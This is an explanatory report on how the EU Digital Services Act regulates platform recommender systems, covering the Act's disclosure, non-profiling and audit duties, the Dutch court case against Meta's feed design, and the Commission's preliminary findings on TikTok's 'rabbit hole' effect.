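# How the EU Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems, and what audits of them show

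## What does the Digital Services Act require of a recommender system?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on the conduct of online platforms. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed it in October 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official legal database, lists it as in force. Much of the Act deals with illegal content, advertising and online shops, but several articles concern recommender systems, the automated systems a platform uses to suggest posts, videos or products to its users and to decide how prominently each one appears.

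A company's duties under the Act depend on its size. Almost every online platform has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated them. The Act calls these services "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines". Their duties are nearly the same, so "very large platform" here means either. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando among the companies that run them.

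### How a feed gets its order

Before a social network can rank anything, its system has to gather candidates, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand posts that this user might plausibly want to see. A machine-learning model, trained on past behaviour, then estimates for each candidate the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

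$$\text{score}(\text{post}) = \sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(a \mid \text{user}, \text{post})$$

Here *a* stands for each possible action and *w*ₐ is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Systems in actual use add filters and other rules, such as one that stops a single account from filling the screen, but the ranking code that X has released follows this general pattern.

An invented example with two posts and two actions shows how much hangs on the weights.

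| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 20 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.225 |

With a weight of 1 on likes and 20 on replies, post A scores 1 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.45 and beats post B at 0.30. If the company cuts the weight on replies to 5, B wins by 0.225 to 0.15. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same, but the feed now favours the post that draws likes over the post that draws replies. The order flips at a reply weight of 10, where both posts score 0.25. The weights therefore determine the objective, which is the quantity that the system maximises.

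### What every platform must disclose

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to all providers of online platforms that use recommender systems. Article 19 makes the only general exception, for micro and small enterprises. Summaries of the law sometimes make this unclear. For example, the law firm Freshfields lists Article 27 among the requirements for the largest platforms and search engines.

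Under Article 27(1), a platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to change or influence those parameters. Under Article 27(2), it must give at least the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what it suggests, and the reasons for their relative importance.

Suppose the company behind the invented feed writes that it considers how likely a user is to like or reply to a post, and that replies count for more because they lead to conversations. This more or less meets Article 27(2), since it gives the criteria and a reason for their relative importance. But the statement would be equally true with a reply weight of 20 or 5, and those weights put different posts at the top of the feed. The article doesn't require the company to disclose the weights. It requires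 *reasons* for the criteria's relative importance, which the company can give without numbers, although one could argue that a proper explanation of relative importance has to include magnitudes.

Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) doubted that explaining a recommender system in the terms of service, which few people open, would provide meaningful transparency.

Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several options for ordering content must let users select one and change it at any time, through a control they can reach directly from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. The paragraph does not require a platform to offer more than one option, so a small video site with a single feed already complies with this paragraph.

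Articles 25 and 28 also apply to online platforms in general. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, except where EU consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, and bans advertising based on profiling to users the platform is reasonably certain are minors.

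### What very large platforms must do in addition

Article 27(3) lets companies decide whether to offer users a choice of recommender options, but Article 38 requires the largest services to offer one. For each of their recommender systems, very large platforms and search engines must provide at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The binding version of the Act, published in the EU's Official Journal in October 2022, includes search engines in Articles 38 and 40(3). The September 2022 copy from the European Parliament and Council mentions only platforms in those articles, which may explain why some summaries leave search engines out.

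Article 38 is a single sentence that restricts an input. As worded, it would allow a company to rank posts by how many replies they get from the public at large and keep its weight of 20, because the company would not be predicting anything about the particular user. The article also does not make the non-profiling option the default.

The duty with the widest scope is risk assessment. Article 34 requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four categories:

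- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being

Recital 83, in the explanatory preamble, adds that risks in the last category may come from interface design that stimulates behavioural addiction. Article 34(2) lists the factors a company must take into account, and the first is the design of its recommender systems. So a company whose recommender gives heavy weight to replies should consider, for instance, whether this weighting shows provocative posts to more people.

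Article 35 then requires the same companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. These "may include" any of eleven listed measures. One is testing and adapting recommender systems, and others are changing content moderation, running awareness campaigns and verifying users' ages. The company initially chooses which to use.

Under Article 37, the platform must pay an independent firm each year to audit its compliance with all of Chapter III of the Act, which contains every duty described so far. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises. It may not take a fee that depends on the result, may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the preceding twelve months, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or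 "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It may reject them if it explains why and sets out any alternative measures it has taken.

Article 40 opens the systems to three groups of outsiders, on different terms:

- **Regulators.** Under Article 40(3), a very large platform must on request explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems, recommender systems included, to the Commission or to the national authority in the country where the company has its EU base. Recital 96 mentions training data and algorithms among the things that regulators may need to see. Here, at last, somebody outside the company can ask for the weights.
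- **Vetted researchers.** Under Article 40(4), researchers whom the national authority has approved can receive non-public data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.
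- **Other researchers.** Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their visible like counts. Researchers at non-profit bodies qualify, without a vetting procedure, if they meet some of the same conditions.

### Who enforces the Act

Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties of very large platforms. It shares the power to enforce their general duties, such as those in Articles 25, 27 and 28, with the country where the platform has its main establishment. That country's authorities may act unless the Commission has already opened proceedings over the same infringement. For smaller platforms, the home country enforces the rules. Each member state has a lead enforcement authority, called the Digital Services Coordinator.

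A Commission case usually begins with requests for information. The Commission can also inspect premises and order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms. If it suspects an infringement, it may open formal proceedings. Before ruling against the company, it must send preliminary findings that set out its provisional view and the measures it thinks would solve the problem. The company can see the file, subject to limits, and has at least 14 days to reply. The Commission then either closes the case or adopts a non-compliance decision, with an order to end the infringement and a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company can also end the case earlier by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If the infringement concerns one of the extra duties of very large platforms, the company must also draw up an action plan and have an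 independent auditor check that it carries the plan out.

The procedure is slow. The Commission sent preliminary findings to X in July 2024 and did not issue its decision, which included a fine of €120 million, until December 2025. According to Peers, this was the only non-compliance decision under the Act as of 20 February 2026. It concerned X's "blue tick" verification marks, its repository of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. It did not cover how X ranks posts, and the Commission opened proceedings on X's recommender systems only in January 2026.

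X has challenged the decision before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Act also gives users the right to complain to their national Digital Services Coordinator and to seek compensation for damage. Peers considers it unsettled whether individuals can also sue very large platforms directly for breaking the Act, although a Dutch court has ruled against Meta in a dispute over its feed options.

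### Why the Act sets no objective

These articles regulate the process around the ranking, the information companies give about it, and the choices users have. They do not specify what a recommender system should maximise, or rule out maximising engagement (clicks, likes, replies, viewing time).

Freedom of expression is one reason for the law not to go further. Choosing what to show people is close to editing, and a government that prescribed the goal of every feed would influence what 450 million people read. EU courts have treated even the existing, milder rules as limits on companies' rights. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, held that the duties in Articles 34 to 43 interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they can be costly and can require complex technical solutions. According to Peers, it also accepted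 that Article 38 limits Amazon's freedom of expression. The court found both limits justified. For Article 38, it relied on the rule's small effect, since Amazon needs to offer only one feed without profiling and can keep its profiled one. Amazon has appealed.

That argument would not support a compulsory objective, because the company would have no other feed to keep. The court also drew on human rights case law that allows more interference with commercial expression than with political expression. This helps the Commission against an online shop, but it would help much less against a social network full of political argument.

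Regulators also know much less than the companies do. The same Act covers a bookshop's suggestions, a video app and a search engine, and it is hard to think of one objective that suits them all. Even if the law set a reasonable-sounding objective, such as user satisfaction as measured by surveys, the company would still write the survey and choose the weights, which it could change far faster than a legislature can amend a law. Reviglio and Fabbri offer a more hopeful argument for regulating choice in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, where they suggest that Articles 27 and 38 could reverse users' traditionally passive role.

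The case against letting platforms choose what they optimise for starts with Recital 79 of the Act, which observes that very large platforms generally optimise their design for business models that often depend on advertising, and that this can cause "societal concerns". Legislators recognised this source of harm but left the choice to the platforms. The company that profits from the objective also writes the risk assessment, picks the remedy and pays the auditor, and the auditor has no legal standard for a good objective against which to judge the company's weights. Giving users a choice of feed does not solve this, because many of the risks in Article 34 are collective. Someone who switches to a chronological feed is still affected by the result of an election in which other voters did not switch.

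This criticism is strong against Articles 27 and 38 but weaker against Article 35, which requires measures to be effective. Under Recital 88, companies may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations". If a company's own assessment or the Commission's investigation traced a serious risk to the weight on replies, and nothing milder worked, leaving the weight at 20 would be hard to reconcile with Article 35. The Commission could order the company to remedy the infringement even though Parliament had never named an objective. It would first have to prove the link between the weight and the harm for each service. Its preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design are an early attempt at such a case.

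## Can users turn off profiling, and does it give them a real choice?

The Commission could take years to trace a harm to a single ranking weight. Article 38 gives users a quicker remedy by entitling them to leave the profiled feed altogether. Its usefulness depends on what feed the company offers instead, whether users can find the setting, and whether their choice persists.

### What the companies offer

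Several social networks have met the duty with a feed of posts from accounts the user already follows, newest first. Meta added one to Instagram and Facebook in March 2022, before the Act applied. In 2023, TikTok instead let European users fill their main feed with videos popular in their area and worldwide. Such a feed can still favour videos that get more engagement, which Article 38 allows.

The table below shows what options four services gave users for turning off profiling in early 2026. The details on Meta's apps come from *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom's summary of the summons it served on Meta. Those on YouTube and LinkedIn come from *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), by the Brussels-based network European Digital Rights (EDRi). Both organisations were arguing a case, but their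 descriptions of buttons and menus are easy to check.

| Service | What replaces the profiled feed | Where users find it | Does the choice last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Followed accounts, newest first | Behind the logo on Android, in a drop-down menu on iPhones | Only in the Netherlands |
| Facebook | Chronological feeds | In a separate menu (at the feed itself in the Netherlands) | Only in the Netherlands |
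| YouTube | An empty home page, with some suggestions beside a playing video | Five steps into the settings on the web, seven on Android | Yes, but the home page keeps prompting users to switch back |
| LinkedIn | Most recent posts first | At the top of the feed | Yes |

The Netherlands is an exception because Bits of Freedom took Meta to court.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom sued in September 2025, seven weeks before a Dutch general election. It acted for all Dutch users of the two apps, about 9.9 million on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram, and used summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can order provisional measures. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, sets out its four complaints:

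- Users could not reach the non-profiling feeds directly and easily.
- The apps put users back on the profiled feed at every new session, and also when they moved between sections.
- Users had no way to make a choice that lasted.
- Anyone who did switch got a noticeably different interface without essential functions. Direct access to messages was one of the things they lost.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court agreed with most of this. It held that an app must remember the option a user selects, although Article 27(3) does not say so explicitly. The court reasoned that a user who picks the chronological feed has made an active choice and does not reverse it by opening another section of the app. It found that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue", contrary to Article 25 and to the purpose of Articles 27(3) and 38. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure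 Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) describes the reset as a "dark pattern", a design that distorts people's choices.

According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the judge assessed access to non-profiling feeds separately for each screen. Instagram's home page passed on iPhones and on the web, where a visible menu offered the switch, but failed on Android. Facebook's home page failed because users had to go through a menu to find the chronological feeds. Reels, Facebook's short-video section, had no non-profiling version, and the court did not accept a search page as a substitute.

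The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice across sections and sessions, and to make the option directly accessible on the screens that had failed that requirement. It cited Meta's own comment sections, where a user can press "For you" or "Latest", as a model. If Meta did not comply within two weeks, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Bits of Freedom won Dutch users a better way out of the profiled feed but lost its claim for fuller disclosure of the ranking parameters, so users learned nothing new about what the feed maximises. In its summons, the group argued that Meta named only some general signals behind its ranking, without giving their relative importance or the reasons for it, both of which Article 27(2) requires. CADE reports that the court declined to order the fuller disclosure in a fast-track case.

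Meta told AFP, as carried by SpaceDaily, that it fundamentally disagreed and that it had already made substantial changes and informed Dutch users of their options. In court it had argued that any measures should lapse after the election, and that it would need six to twelve months to build them. Fabbri observes that these two arguments together meant nothing would change. Meta also maintained that the matter belonged to the Commission and European regulators, not national courts.

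Meta appealed within weeks and asked for more time. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) that the changes affected the core of its systems and required privacy and security checks and approval from Apple and Google, but that it could finish by the end of January 2026. The court gave it until 31 December. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January, about three months after the first ruling, so the estimate of six to twelve months was far too long. Around 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while Meta fixed bugs. If that share was similar on both apps, about 400,000 people on Facebook alone were affected.

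Meta dropped its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore ruled mainly on urgency and penalties. It did not decide whether the lower court had read the Act correctly, so its ruling adds less to the authority of the first than it may seem to. Campaigners have since quoted the judgment as confirming Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct", but the court put "alleged" before that phrase and was describing what the claims aimed to stop.

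The appeal court doubled the cap on penalties to €10 million, since Meta would have reached the old cap in 50 days. It also rejected a complaint that iPhone users could not be expected to understand the small arrow that opens Instagram's feed menu. Neither court ruled on the functions that disappear when someone switches feeds, because Bits of Freedom raised the issue but based no claim on it. A company could therefore obey both judgments and still make the alternative feed less convenient than the profiled one.

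Meta told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the Act and would fight the case in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom reported in May 2026 that Meta had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. That court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but will not re-examine the facts. Bits of Freedom also spent months using Meta's apps to see whether the company obeyed the orders, and described this in August 2026 in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's").

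### The Irish investigations

A Dutch judgment binds Meta only in the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only there. For the rest of the EU, the main authority is Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator of Ireland, where Meta has its European base. Bits of Freedom, EDRi and two partner organisations complained to the regulator on behalf of an Irish user in April 2025, before the Dutch case began. On 5 May 2026, it opened separate investigations into Facebook and Instagram.

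Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) cites Articles 27(3) and 25(1). It omits Article 38 because only the European Commission can enforce that article. The Irish regulator can therefore examine whether users can easily reach and keep the feed without profiling, and whether the interface steers them away from it, but it cannot decide whether that feed satisfies Article 38. It can fine Meta, and its decision could change the apps across the EU.

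The Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'* reports that Meta disagreed with any suggestion of a breach and said it had announced a non-profiling option in 2023. Nobody disputes that the option exists, and Meta's reply addresses Article 38, which requires such an option, better than Article 27(3), which requires platforms to make their options easy to select.

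In July 2026 Meta went to court to halt the inquiries, The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026) reported. On 18 November the High Court rejected a challenge by X to an investigation by the same regulator. The judge called the ruling a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter rulings in other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk's 'lead' challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). If Meta's challenge is one of those cases, it looks unlikely to succeed.

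### YouTube's empty home page

At Meta the dispute is mostly about how users reach the option without profiling, but at YouTube it is also about whether that option exists. EDRi tested YouTube in February 2026 and complained to the Belgian regulator in March. It found that the only way to turn off profiling is to switch off YouTube History, the list of videos a user has watched. Google warns users, at sign-up and in the settings, that this can affect their recommendations and make its other services less personal, but nowhere tells them that an option without profiling exists. Users who switch the history off also give up their watch history, and their home page then shows only a prompt to turn it back on, which takes two clicks.

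EDRi's strongest legal point concerns the blank home page. Article 38 applies to each recommender system separately, and the home page has its own. YouTube still shows suggestions next to a playing video after the switch, which EDRi presumes are not based on profiling, so the company evidently can make suggestions without it. It is hard to see how a page that recommends nothing can count as an option *for a recommender system*, even though Google could answer that an empty page involves no profiling and that the Act does not say how full a feed must be. The Amsterdam court's treatment of Facebook Reels supports the same conclusion. EDRi suggests that YouTube fill the page with the videos other users watch most, and separate the choice about profiling from the watch history.

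The Belgian regulator can't settle the matter itself, because Google's European base is also in Ireland. EDRi proposed that the regulator ask the Commission to examine the complaint.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission has dealt with Articles 27 and 38 mainly in cases about online shops. In June 2025 it made commitments by the Chinese marketplace AliExpress binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender systems. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein, in part over whether Shein discloses the main parameters of its recommender systems and offers an easily accessible option without profiling. Neither step is a ruling on what the two articles require.

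According to Fabbri, the Commission had still not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3) by the summer of 2026. Fabbri thinks American political pressure is at best a partial explanation, since the Commission had heavily fined Apple and Meta under another law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission may also prefer to let companies redesign their apps and then judge the result, because they could easily challenge any design it prescribed on technical grounds. As a result, a judge in a fast-track Dutch case has written the most detailed account of what the choice must look like.

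The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission has been preparing, could add limits on addictive design and give users more control over personalisation. It is not yet in force.

### Does switching help the people who do it?

Two large experiments in the United States are relevant here. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes one conducted with Meta during the 2020 election, with 23,391 consenting users on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen part of each sample got a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual one.

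People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from politically moderate friends. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and how polarised their views were did not measurably change.

Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around that election. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures made the ordinary feed look better than it normally would. The result on untrustworthy sources may therefore not hold at other times.

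The later experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more active, and their opinions became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in the opposite direction.

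The explanation is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The same explanation fits the Facebook result, since that study only switched the algorithm off. This is a problem for Article 38, because a feed of followed accounts still includes accounts that people followed because of the recommender. The option would probably do more for new users than for people who switch after years on the platform, yet YouTube's sign-up screens do not mention it.

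### Why might few people switch?

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many Europeans use these options. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a system without profiling. Few people are probably using any setting that is off by default and takes seven steps to reach.

The companies' best explanation would be that people like personalised feeds. Profiling finds things that a user would never have searched for, and a chronological feed can be dull for someone who follows few accounts. The fall in time spent on Facebook fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence of what people would choose if asked, because engagement-based feeds are built to increase something close to time spent. On X, where the chronological feed is in a tab beside the default, a sizeable minority of participants were already using it when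 the experiment began.

The other explanation is that the alternatives are hard to find and worse than they need to be. The Amsterdam court's findings support the first point for Meta, and EDRi's test supports both for YouTube. If few people choose YouTube's blank page, we can infer almost nothing about whether they like profiling. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but as long as companies hide the switch, low take-up is poor evidence that users like profiling.

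Since January 2026, Meta's apps have given Dutch users a visible and lasting switch for turning off profiling, while Belgians and Germans have had the old design. Comparing how many people turn off profiling in each country could help show why others leave it on. If the number rose sharply in the Netherlands but not in Belgium or Germany, the old design was holding people back. If it barely changed in the Netherlands, most users may prefer the profiled feed or not care enough to change the default. Meta has the figures, and the Commission can require it to hand them over.

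## Do risk assessments and yearly audits reach what a feed is built to maximise?

People who stay on the profiled feed, whether by choice or because they never found how to switch, depend on the Act's other safeguards, chiefly risk assessment, mitigation and the yearly audit. TikTok is a useful test of these duties. Its main feed, For You, can show a person video after video about sadness, dieting or body image, and the Commission has examined what the company did about it.

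### How TikTok rated the risk

TikTok calls this kind of repetition "Concentrated Content". In its 2025 risk assessment, the company acknowledges that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what a person sees, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) criticises how TikTok measured the problem.

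TikTok rates Concentrated Content only as part of a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely", which gives a risk of "Medium-High" before mitigation and "Medium" after it. For adults, TikTok attributes the risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", and so more to users' habits than to the ranking.

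TikTok's main measure against repetition is "dispersion", which uses models designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are harmless in a single video but may become a problem when viewed repeatedly. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. Dispersion also does not seem to change what the ranking is built to maximise. If the ranking favours whatever holds a person's attention, and sad videos hold it, dispersion has to keep counteracting the ranking.

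To support its lower risk rating after mitigation, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so, as Isola points out, removals don't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the feed changed afterwards.

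Even a direct count of sad videos could mislead if TikTok averaged it over all users. Suppose 99 people each see one such video in every hundred, and one person sees 80. The average is 1.79 in a hundred, which looks harmless. A useful assessment would report how many users get long runs of similar videos, and how that number changes when TikTok switches dispersion on.

TikTok could have directly measured the effect of design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects by comparing users who received them with users who did not. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, concerning a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld the changes. The group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos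 related to sadness and suicide.

The gap between what companies study and what they publish extends beyond this case. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compares EU risk assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. Meta and TikTok had both studied how recommenders and notifications prolong use, but their EU assessments dealt mainly with harmful content and gave comparatively little evidence about design. Meta had also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use optional "take a break" features.

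### What the auditors tested

The yearly audit could in principle expose a weak risk assessment. The firms that carry it out mostly use the methods of financial auditing, which *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes. Auditors inspect documents, settings and samples of code, watch staff follow a procedure, question managers, ask third parties for confirmation, and sometimes repeat a procedure themselves. These checks show that a control existed and worked when it was tested. An approval process in an accounts department will probably work the same way a month later, but a recommender may not, because it keeps learning from new data and its engineers keep changing it.

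Solarova and colleagues studied four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok. On Article 27(3), which requires a direct and easy way to choose between feed options, the two firms did rather different things:

- **YouTube:** EY changed the options, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that a user's choice influenced the main parameters. It gave no measure of how much.
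- **Facebook and Instagram:** EY checked that users could select and change an option, and that the control was easy to reach. Its reports on the two apps are nearly identical.
- **TikTok:** KPMG could not determine whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period. It wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made".

KPMG's admission about what it could not test would probably apply to any large recommender, yet TikTok got a negative conclusion, while EY gave YouTube a positive one without publishing figures to support it. An auditor that admits what it cannot test therefore gives its client a worse result than one that does not, and the client chooses the auditor. The public reports omit confidential annexes, so EY may have done more than it published.

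Auditors checking compliance with Article 38 can confirm that an alternative feed exists. Confirming that the feed is free of profiling is much harder, since a company could drop some personal data and still infer a user's interests from the rest. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors also run accounts that imitate users and record what the system recommends.

EY found the option on Facebook "directly and easily accessible", but the Amsterdam court ruled in October 2025 that Facebook's home page failed this requirement. The audit period had ended more than a year before the ruling, and Meta may have changed the app in between, so the two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other. They do suggest that EY applied a more lenient standard. The Act doesn't define "easily accessible", which leaves each auditor to decide what counts.

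None of these tests examined what the feed is built to maximise. An auditor can confirm that a switch works without asking what the default feed maximises, and has no reason to ask under Articles 27(3) and 38. It does have a reason under Article 34, because it must check whether the company properly considered how its recommender affects systemic risks. But an auditor may decline to give a view where the Commission is already investigating, as KPMG did on TikTok's general duty to protect minors under Article 28(1).

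KPMG, one of the auditors, reports that 79% of opinions in the second round of audits were positive and 6% negative. Each opinion counts equally in these figures, so a missing line in the terms and conditions may affect the totals as much as a failure to assess harm to teenagers. The third round is due in late 2026. If TikTok's auditor gives an opinion on dispersion then, readers can compare it with the Commission's.

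### The Commission's findings on rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings on what it calls the "rabbit hole effect". According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and this can damage mental health when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers vulnerable adults and minors especially at risk.

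TikTok had identified some of the problems, but in the Commission's view it did not properly analyse how its recommender could draw people into repeated exposure. The Commission also found the safeguards ineffective. Dispersion did not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), one reason was that the system put viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

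Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" posts. This makes the case clearer, because TikTok cannot solve the problem by deleting more videos, only by changing what the feed selects.

The Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. According to Martin, one official told journalists that the tests had not really needed the exact algorithm because the Commission "had enough information without it."

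Investigators could plausibly prove a breach from the outside, because they can see that a feed keeps returning to a subject after a user has asked it to stop. An analysis of videos is weaker evidence of how the feed affects people's health, which would ideally be tested in an experiment. However, Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission does not have to prove that a particular teenager became ill.

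TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and a distortion of how the platform is built, and said that it gave users "direct and intuitive control" (AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026). The claim about control should be fairly easy to test by checking what happens to the feed after someone presses "not interested".

### What the Commission wants changed

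The Commission said TikTok needs to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. The first two changes would change what the feed is built to maximise.

Suppose a feed scores each video by adding the chance that a user will watch it to the end and the chance of a like, each with a weight of 1. It subtracts 0.3 if the user has asked to see less of the subject.

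| | Chance of watching to the end | Chance of a like | Asked to see less? | Score | Score without viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad video | 0.90 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| Cooking video | 0.50 | 0.10 | No | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The sad video initially ranks above the cooking video, even though the user has asked not to see it, because the prediction about viewing outweighs that request. If TikTok stopped counting viewing, the cooking video would easily rank first. It would also rank first if TikTok kept counting viewing but raised the penalty above 0.35. The Commission is asking for both kinds of change, and the one affecting viewing time is much more drastic.

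A remedy that removes viewing time is also open to interpretation. Viewing time can be an input, which the system uses to guess what a person likes, or a target, which the system tries to increase. A company might remove it from one role and keep it in the other. It could also switch to close substitutes, such as replays or how quickly someone scrolls on. Investigators would probably need access to the algorithm to check the remedy, even if they found the problem without it.

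The Commission lists liking and watching among the interactions that lead users into rabbit holes, but a company could claim that a like is an explicit preference. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) argues, however, that people often like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it. A button labelled "show me more of this" would be better evidence of a preference, though far fewer people would press it.

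Officials said the case addressed "a business model" and was, to their knowledge, the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. They also presented the case as preparation for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. That law would forbid platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Read literally, the ban would not cover a feed that also gave a tiny weight to a survey answer.

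### How far the cases have got

None of this binds TikTok yet, and the Act sets no deadline for a decision. A Commission spokesperson said that TikTok had been cooperative so far and that the aim was to fix the problem, not to impose a fine (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*). The case could therefore end in commitments, as one about TikTok's advertising transparency did in December 2025. TikTok might then offer milder changes than ones that reduce viewing time.

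The Commission has several other cases that touch on feed design. The table gives their state on 6 November 2026.

| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| Meta | Rabbit holes | Under investigation since May 2024, no findings |
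| X | Risks from its recommender systems | Proceedings since January 2026, apparently no findings |

The entry for X is an inference, based on the fact that officials described the November findings as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

The February case against TikTok was broader and less precise about ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the recommender as one of four features, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll and introduce effective screen-time breaks. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, it also asked the company to adapt its recommender. A company could do much of this without changing what its feed is built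 to maximise. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Tech Policy Press, published in *The EU Wants to Label Addictive Design a Systemic Risk*.

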